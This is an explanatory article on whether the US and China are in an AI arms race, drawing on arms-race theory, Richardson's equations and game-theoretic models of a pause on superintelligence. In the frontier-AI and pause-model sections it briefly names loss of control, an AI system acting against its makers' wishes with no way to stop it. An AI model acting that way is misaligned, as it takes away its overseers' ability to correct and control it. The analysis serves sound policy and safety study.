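# AI arms races between great powers and whether regulation can avert them

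## What an arms race is and which AI races are meant

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military capability faster than usual in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build warships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, officials and journalists have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly with the United States and China in mind. The worry is that each government will hurry because the other does, leaving both less safe than if they had gone slower. Regulation might prevent this, or the pressure to race might undermine regulation. Which happens depends partly on the kind of race, and people use "AI arms race" to mean several.

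### Racing, modernising and escalating

Armed forces buy new equipment all the time, so a definition of an arms race has to exclude routine modernisation, such as replacing old aircraft with better ones, even when a state has a particular enemy in mind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. For Wallace, an arms race occurs when two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them and not domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and racing growth above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or give no number, but unusually rapid growth is a common criterion.

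The condition about causes is the hardest to check. Two military budgets can rise together because each country has a powerful arms industry, or because both are reacting to a third country, so parallel increases are weak evidence of a race.

Commercial competition differs from an arms race because a firm that falls behind loses customers and revenue, while a state that falls behind fears attack or coercion.

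Escalation is also different from an arms race, because it concerns the use of weapons, not their accumulation. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model one form of it as a chain of events: a smaller war breaks out, great powers enter it on opposite sides, pressure to do more builds, and attempts to calm the conflict fail. The chain does not include the size of the arsenals. States can race for decades without fighting, and some wars have started without an arms race. The two processes are still connected, since faster weapons leave leaders less time to stop a crisis from getting worse.

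### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that steps one state takes to be safer often make its rival less safe, and the rival responds. Jervis's example of this security dilemma is the naval rivalry before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but he noted that the British often overlooked that their own fleet, whatever its purpose, left Germany's colonies and overseas trade vulnerable.

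The severity of the dilemma depends on what happens to a state that holds back while its rival arms. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other powers intended because it was an island, but Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to model a rival who will exploit restraint, and the stag hunt to model one who will return it.

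*Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Dan Weld, who imagined each side in an AI weapons race insisting that it was not racing, promising to make its own weapons more accurate, and asking the other to relax.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe this back-and-forth mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the result, a pair of equations:

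dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, measured for instance by yearly military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast they change. The constant k is how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and l is how strongly the second reacts to the first's. The constants a and b represent what Richardson called "fatigue", meaning that the more a country already spends, the more the burden slows further spending. The constants g and h represent grievance, a hostility that would make each country arm even if the other had no weapons.

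Suppose the two countries are alike, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, and start from the same level of arms. Arms stop growing when kx − x + 1 = 0, so each side settles at 1/(1 − k).

| Reaction strength (k = l) | Level at which each side settles | Time to close half the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 |
| above 1 | none: arms grow without limit | none |

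The jump from 2 to 10 comes entirely from stronger reactions, since cost and hostility are the same in every row. The last column shows why a real race can be hard to judge. If the unit of time is a year, two countries with k = l = 0.9 that start with no arms need about seven years to get halfway to their ceiling. For much of that time, an observer would struggle to tell their build-up from an endless one.

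When the countries differ, arms settle only if ab is greater than kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret ab as self-restraint and kl as mutual fear. Because kl is the product of the two countries' reactions, a weak reaction by one can offset a strong reaction by the other. With fatigue and grievance still at 1, if one country reacts at strength 2 and its rival at 0.4, arms settle at 15 for the first country and 7 for the rival instead of growing without limit.

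Faria and Martynyuk also add a delay to account for the time that intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building take. If the delay is long enough, arms levels that would otherwise settle into a balance swing back and forth instead. By their formula, the threshold in the example is a delay of about 1.05 time units when k = l = 0.5, and about 0.83 when k = l = 0.9.

Regulation could act on any of the terms:

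- **Reaction (k and l).** Inspections or shared information might stop a country from arming against a threat that it has only imagined. Cutting the reaction from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers each side's arms from 10 to 2.
- **Cost (a and b).** Licensing rules, taxes or compulsory safety tests make each further step more expensive. Doubling a and b while reactions stay at 0.9 brings arms down from 10 to about 0.9.
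- **Hostility (g and h).** Settling a territorial dispute might halve the grievance terms, which at 0.9 would halve arms to 5. If k and l exceed 1, though, better relations slow the race without stopping it. Even with no grievance at all, any arms the two sides already hold will keep growing.

A single measure can have opposing effects. For example, a ban on selling chips to a rival raises the rival's costs but may well make it more hostile.

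The equations are useful for sorting policies by what they would change, but much less useful for predicting how many weapons a country will have in ten years. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which did grow exponentially. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan were a more promising case between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model also leaves out any decision to use force.

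### Three AI races

**Weapons and command.** Armed forces are putting AI into drones, targeting, planning and the systems commanders use to direct operations. The warning against an arms race in the Asilomar AI Principles, a widely discussed list from 2017, covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Much of the competition is over speed. Scharre cites Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster than American humans could, even if the decisions were bad. Each side then has a reason to automate because the other is doing so. Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars are likely to accelerate this race, because they show which AI systems work in battle and spread that knowledge.

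**Cyber operations.** AI can search software for weaknesses, write code that exploits them, and help defenders find and fix them. According to Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview, Scharre thinks cyberwarfare will probably see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI, because it needs no physical supply lines and already moves at machine speed. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had this race in mind in 2018 when they called for international rules on AI in cyber defence.

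**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building them takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Many of the firms involved are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some expect superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all important tasks, to follow soon after. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this might happen because AI that helps with AI research could produce better AI, which would help more, and so on. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, coming second would do a state great harm, and every state would be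 in the position of Austria in Jervis's account.

Analysts dispute how decisive that lead would be. Some fear that advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines and destroy its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear of losing the ability to retaliate could by itself make states quick to attack. They also name loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it, as a danger that earlier arms races did not have.

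The three races overlap, since a frontier model that writes good code can also help to attack a network or plan a military operation. But rules for one race do not easily carry over to the others. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not restrict the training of frontier models, and a limit on training runs would do little about drones that use small, cheap models. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the field more finely and count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to integrate AI into the economy and one to shape the technology that other countries use.

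### How well the word "arms" fits

Scharre's first objection to the phrase is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge makes the same comparison. AI is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, often in the same product. For example, software that recognises a returning customer's face can also identify a military target.

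It also matters who builds the technology. In the Cold War, military research came first and civilian products followed. Kaspersen noted in *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race* (2016) that this order had reversed, with private firms increasingly developing the technology first and drawing talent away from the armed forces. CEPA, a think tank, adds that profit motivates the leading AI companies and that their main products are not weapons. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes American developers racing each other towards AGI, and cites estimates that US spending on data centres and computing infrastructure will reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027.

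Wallace's test, which rests on military budgets, therefore misses much of the activity. An estimate that Scharre cites put US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. By that measure there was no arms race. But a commercial model that an army can license next year adds to military power without having appeared in a military budget. AI capability also can't be counted the way aircraft or missiles can. Chatham House (2026) describes a boom in dual-use technology and a blurring of the boundary between the civil and military sectors.

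The term "arms race" fits AI weapons well, cyber tools fairly well, and frontier models only in part. Schmid and three co-authors proposed "innovation race" as an alternative in 2025. According to a summary by PEASEC, a German research group, they found that economic and security interests mix with a desire for status. But a milder label does not remove the security dilemma, and states have applied arms-race reasoning to civilian technology before. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off if both it and Russia built lines there, but would be much worse off if only Russia built one. The memorandum therefore favoured building, though Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

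### Averting a race, limiting it, making it less dangerous

Arms control is an agreement between rivals that limits what weapons or capabilities they may build, hold or use. It aims to do more than reduce the number of weapons. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) traces the most widely used definition to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They wrote in 1961 that even potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of arms competition, and curbing the violence if war occurs. *The Future of Arms Control* doubts that arms control necessarily reduces the level of armament.

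The question of whether regulation can stop an AI arms race can mean whether it can avert the race, limit it, or make it less dangerous. Averting a race means preventing the cycle of reaction from taking hold, or ending it. Limiting a race means capping some part of it, such as the number of warheads or the compute that goes into a single model, while the rivalry continues. Making a race less dangerous may leave the number of weapons or the amount of compute unchanged but reduce the chance that they lead to war or an accident. A hotline between leaders and a rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch both reduce that chance.

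These goals can conflict. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, and it works between nuclear powers only if each could still strike back after an attack. Krepon quotes an essay from the same period in which Henry Kissinger concluded that both sides should work to make their retaliatory forces invulnerable. On that view, the safer course could require each rival to build more.

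## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

Wallace's spending figures omit most of what private firms build, so judging the rivalry between the United States and China requires broader tests. An arms race should have a military or strategic purpose, each side should be responding to the other, and the pace should be faster than commerce alone would produce. By these tests, the two countries come closest to an arms race in weapons and military command. In cyber operations, secrecy hides most of the evidence. In frontier AI, American companies are clearly racing one another, but analysts disagree about whether China's government has joined that race.

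### Stated aims

American politicians of both parties talk about a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a clip that Brookings played in June 2026, the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how such language affects American law, quotes both the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China") and the Republican Ted Cruz.

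The Trump administration is vague about what winning the race means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and global dominance as its goal. Yet Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the plan names China only twice, and that the national security strategy of the same year stresses economics. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined victory in terms of market share, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

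China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed many people in Washington. China's later AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but Transformer points out that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI". Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further and writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

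Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of China's armed forces. He wants them to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century.

### Weapons and command

In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said an AI arms race was possible but that the United States was "not yet in it". Two years later the US Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, warned of a "digital arms race with China", as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recounts.

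Qi Haotian of Peking University provides the best testimony that each side responds to the other. In an essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi describes a cycle in which one side sees the other's new deployments as pressure and devotes equal or greater resources to catching up. Qi had little reason to exaggerate China's part in this cycle, because China officially says it does not seek an AI arms race and the Tsinghua University centre that published the essay does research for Chinese ministries.

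Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which each side arms mainly to keep what it has, because both armies also hope that AI will shift the balance in their favour. If Qi is right, reassurance alone would not stop them. They compete most directly over battlefield uses of AI, where both want quicker intelligence processing, more autonomous drones and a shorter delay between spotting a target and hitting it. Both governments have been warier about using AI in nuclear weapons.

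The pace of military spending on AI is harder to judge. By Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 per cent a year before inflation, far above Wallace's racing threshold of 10 per cent. But Wallace measured whole military budgets, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. The totals also depend on what counts as AI. Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for 2020, a year before the $800 million request. According to Rodriguez, Scharre has since put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition". Nobody outside the Chinese government can make the same calculation for China, which does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI.

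Some of the American growth may have domestic causes, and Wallace's definition excludes growth of that kind. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His firm won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The data company Palantir, which also pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

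Budgets may be the wrong measure if the two countries are competing to adopt AI. An army can respond to a rival by approving a drone sooner, or by testing it less, without spending much more. There is fairly good evidence that the United States and China are developing AI weapons with each other in mind and responding to each other's moves. The evidence on how fast they are doing so is weak, mostly because half of it is missing.

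### Cyber operations

Governments hide their offensive cyber programmes, so outsiders see little of how one side responds to the other, but the strategic stakes are clearer. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments that already distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation.

Commercial AI drives much of the growth in cyberattack capability, since frontier models that write good code are also useful for attacks. Adam Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly in the frontier labs. Governments therefore need the labs as partners. A country's capacity for cyberattacks can grow quickly without any government decision, and a rival will find it hard to tell this growth from a deliberate build-up.

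### Frontier AI: money, compute and lag

American companies have about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the gap partly to US export controls, which make it harder for Chinese labs to train models on the American scale. American companies also attract far more investment. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised around $2 billion by Transformer's count, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

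The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that the American lead might be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes a "rubber band" pattern in which open models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the frontier within a few months. An article for Lawfare attributes this partly to developers quickly copying one another's methods or distilling a rival's model by training a new one on its outputs.

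The short lag does not show that China is racing. Chinese labs might be trying hard to win with inferior equipment, or they might be following the leader at lower cost, as ordinary firms often do. The shortage of compute is also ambiguous evidence of China's intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That suggests China's strategy is partly an adaptation to scarcity and might change if chips became plentiful.

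Commercial motives explain most of the pace of AI development in the United States. Edelman says the money comes largely from established technology firms, which are moving advertising and other revenue into data centres. The government helps, citing the race with China to justify more energy production and lighter regulation. In November 2025 it also launched the Genesis Mission, which brings frontier models into national research on energy, materials and the life sciences. But companies had already begun the build-up for their own reasons. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, but the evidence for the race among companies is much stronger.

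Each government responds to the other, but to different things. Washington responds to Chinese models. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released one in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Sacks cited the same release to defend Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

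Beijing responds more visibly to American restrictions on chips than to improvements in American models. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which US controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to more of the other, and Brookings reports that Chinese policymakers now have a strong incentive to build a self-reliant chip supply chain. In Richardson's terms, this looks more like grievance than reaction, because China is building chip factories in response to US efforts to hold it back and would have reason to do so even if American labs stopped improving their models.

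### The argument that Washington made up the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race in a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He concludes that the idea of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Writing in The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke reported no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it.

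Transformer traces how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sought billions of dollars from the US government, telling intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the government for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

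Rendall and colleagues draw on the political scientist Jack Snyder to compare this lobbying with past cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on officials and policy commentators, who treat AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses.

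OpenAI would profit from warnings about China whether or not China was racing, so its motive to exaggerate does not show that the warnings are false. The argument depends on evidence about China itself. Several of the writers who provide this evidence have worked together. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two of Rendall's co-authors had already written *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also concludes that no race to AGI is under way. But Lu, Kahl and Kyle Chan reach compatible views of China independently. Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but care most about using it everywhere.

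There is also evidence on the other side:

- **Company goals.** The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has set out a roadmap to superintelligence.
- **State money and secrecy.** *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.
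- **Chinese politics.** Edelman, who thinks Americans use the race mainly to rationalise policies after the fact, says the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

The travel advice is the most suggestive of an arms race, because states in one guard their experts. A company's ambitions are not government policy, and a state bank can lend to robot makers as well as to AGI labs. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, even letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes it is in a race for supremacy.

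China could be a formidable strategic competitor even if it is focused on diffusing AI through its economy rather than racing to superintelligence. A country that puts AI into its factories, ports and laboratories could end up with more military power than one that reaches AGI first and uses it poorly. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to reorder military power and urges the United States and Europe to reverse the decline of their industry as well as their defence sectors.

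Critics often object that AI has no finish line, a point made by Kahl, the Lawfare article and the Lowy Institute. It is a good reply to people who expect the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the world, but the naval race before 1914 had no finish line either. It was an arms race because each side built in response to the other. Even specialists do not agree on what kind of race this is. The experts whom RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) used no single definition.

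### Russia and other powers

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the country leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a remark that opens CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). Russia has not produced a model near the frontier since, and it competes mainly in weapons, which it can test in Ukraine. Most other states have little reason to enter the frontier race because, as oiip observes, they can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building frontier models. But they worry about depending on foreign AI. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard European officials ask what would happen if the United States cut off access to its technology, and whether relying on Chinese models would be any safer. Rhodium Group expects such countries to build AI systems outside the great-power contest. If they succeed, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover less of the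 world's AI.

### Whether calling it a race can make it one

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival, so a false belief can start a race. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls the American rhetoric a "self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

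Richardson's equations show how sensitive a rivalry can be to exaggeration. In the earlier example, both countries react at strength 0.9 and settle at 10. If one of them consistently overestimates the other's arms by 20 per cent, its effective reaction rises from 0.9 to 1.08. It then settles at about 74, and its rival, which sees accurately, at about 68. With an overestimate of 25 per cent, both countries' arms grow without limit. If both react at only 0.5, one would have to overestimate the other's arms fourfold for this to happen. Exaggeration is therefore most dangerous between countries that already react strongly to each other's arms.

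The evidence that rhetoric is spreading an AI race to China is thin. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rhetoric could plausibly spread a race this way, but this is only one anecdote. At the same conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for global AI governance.

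The timing also raises doubts about the claim that talk of an AI race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Americans have been talking about a race with China since 2017, yet those who make this claim also find that China is still not racing to AGI. Either this talk has had little effect or its effect is slow. Restrictions on chips may well matter more than speeches.

The rhetoric has a clearer effect in the United States, where opponents of regulation have used it against state and federal rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the country is sacrificing domestic safeguards to the idea of an arms race. A government can start to behave as if it were in a race even if no other country is racing against it. It is hard to show that arguments about China caused any particular bill to fail, since the companies that opposed it had other reasons to do so.

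Some future developments would help settle the dispute. The strongest evidence of a race would be a decision by Beijing to concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories. Transformer says that a serious state effort to build AGI would require this and that it has not happened. A national plan with superintelligence as a goal would also be evidence of a race, as would an order to stop releasing the best Chinese models for anyone to download, because a state that expected a decisive advantage from AI would be unlikely to give it away. If China kept spreading cheap models and AI tools through its economy even after it had plenty of chips, that would be strong evidence that it had wanted diffusion all along.

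The order of events would help show whether American rhetoric had caused China to concentrate its chips. If China began doing so soon after new export controls, the controls would be the more likely cause. If it began while the United States was selling it more chips and still talking about dominance, the case for a self-fulfilling prophecy would be much stronger.

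## Why rivals race when both might prefer restraint

Two governments can race even when both think a race is dangerous and would prefer that neither raced. Whether an agreement could stop them depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has one standard model for the case where each would still race and another for the case where each would hold back too.

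### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two rival states must each choose between holding back and racing. The tables below give the value of each result to one state, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Each table also applies to the other state, with the roles reversed.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, the best result for a state is to race alone:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
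|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each rival therefore does one point better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points when they could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game, now called the prisoner's dilemma, in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

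In a **trust game**, or stag hunt, the best result is joint restraint:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who prefers venison will still chase a rabbit if he expects someone else to leave first. When two states face the same choice, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will too. If being left behind were worth −9 instead of 1, the state would need to be about 92 per cent sure of its rival's restraint.

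The two games require different rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would not help on their own, since a state that knew its rival was holding back would still race. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that makes racing alone worth less than 3. In a trust game, no penalty is necessary because neither state wants to cheat a partner that is keeping its word. Each state does need assurance, meaning a good reason to believe that the other is holding back.

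Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. A state might race because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and cares most about its own survival. In their view, the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and could undermine liberal democracy.

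*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for when the race becomes a trust game, in which each state prefers to stop if its rival does. If catastrophe would be r times as bad as victory would be good, this happens once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + r). For someone who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and for someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

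### When the security dilemma is mild or severe

Jervis thought the likelihood of cooperation in either game depended most on how much a state would be harmed if its rival exploited it. After the Napoleonic Wars, that harm would have been small for Britain and large for Austria. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

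Cooperation is also easier when states gain little from exploiting a rival and much from working together. Inspections help, and so does dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that a state loses little if the other cheats and can then walk away. Dividing the bargain may be hard with superintelligence, because if a single breakthrough would settle the contest, a state could still lose a great deal if the other cheated at the last step.

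Making a joint race worse for both states usually helps as well, but only up to a point. If a joint race is the worst result for both, the game becomes "Chicken", in which a state does best to hold back if its rival will race. Each state then tries to convince the other that it will race regardless.

Two features of weapons matter too, namely whether attack is easier than defence and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. Jervis combined them into four worlds:

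| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to arm like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be reasonably safe |
| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world only because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage, which trenches and machine guns then proved wrong. When defence is easier and leaders know it, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one. This keeps Richardson's reaction strength below 1, so arms levels settle.

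Rivals cannot easily tell whether a state is developing frontier AI for attack, because a data centre looks much the same whether its models will design drugs or find weaknesses in a rival's networks. Attack would have the advantage over defence if the first state to build superintelligence could overwhelm the others, which many analysts doubt.

### A model of a pause on superintelligence

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and tests whether pausing must be against a state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Critics such as the American Enterprise Institute replied that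 an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

It has five quantities:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the frontrunner leads the laggard in computing power, research progress and wealth. Zero means that they are equal.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better off the winner is than the loser, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
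- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** the harm to both states if the winner loses control, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how far luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.
- **Safety (s):** the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

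If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half for equal rivals. Racing while the other state pauses adds 0.15 to a state's capability. When σ is 0.2 and the rivals are otherwise equal, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent.

Suppose that the states are equal, W is 1 and C is 1.5. A state that races alone wins 68 per cent of the time, and then either keeps control (85 per cent) or loses it (15 per cent). Its expected payoff is therefore 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), or about 0.42. If it loses the race it gets nothing, but there is no catastrophe either, because the rival that won was careful. The same method gives the rest of the table:

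| | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Each column falls into a different one of the model's four "worlds". When C is 0.5, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which belongs to the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is 1.5, each state does best to copy the other, so the two are in a trust game. When C is 2.5, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races. They call this world Safe Harmony.

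For equal rivals, with b standing for (1 − s)/σ, the boundaries are:

Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Pausing is the best reply to a race if C ≥ sW(e^b − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the trust game arises when C is between 0.76 and 2.16. As C rises through that range, a state needs steadily less assurance that its rival will pause. At C = 1, it should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 70 per cent likely to do so, and at C = 1.5 about 30 per cent is enough.

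A C of 0.76 is not very demanding. It means that the drop in value from defeat by the rival to loss of control is about three-quarters as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Leaders who thought that loss of control might kill everyone would put C far higher, unless they saw defeat as almost as bad.

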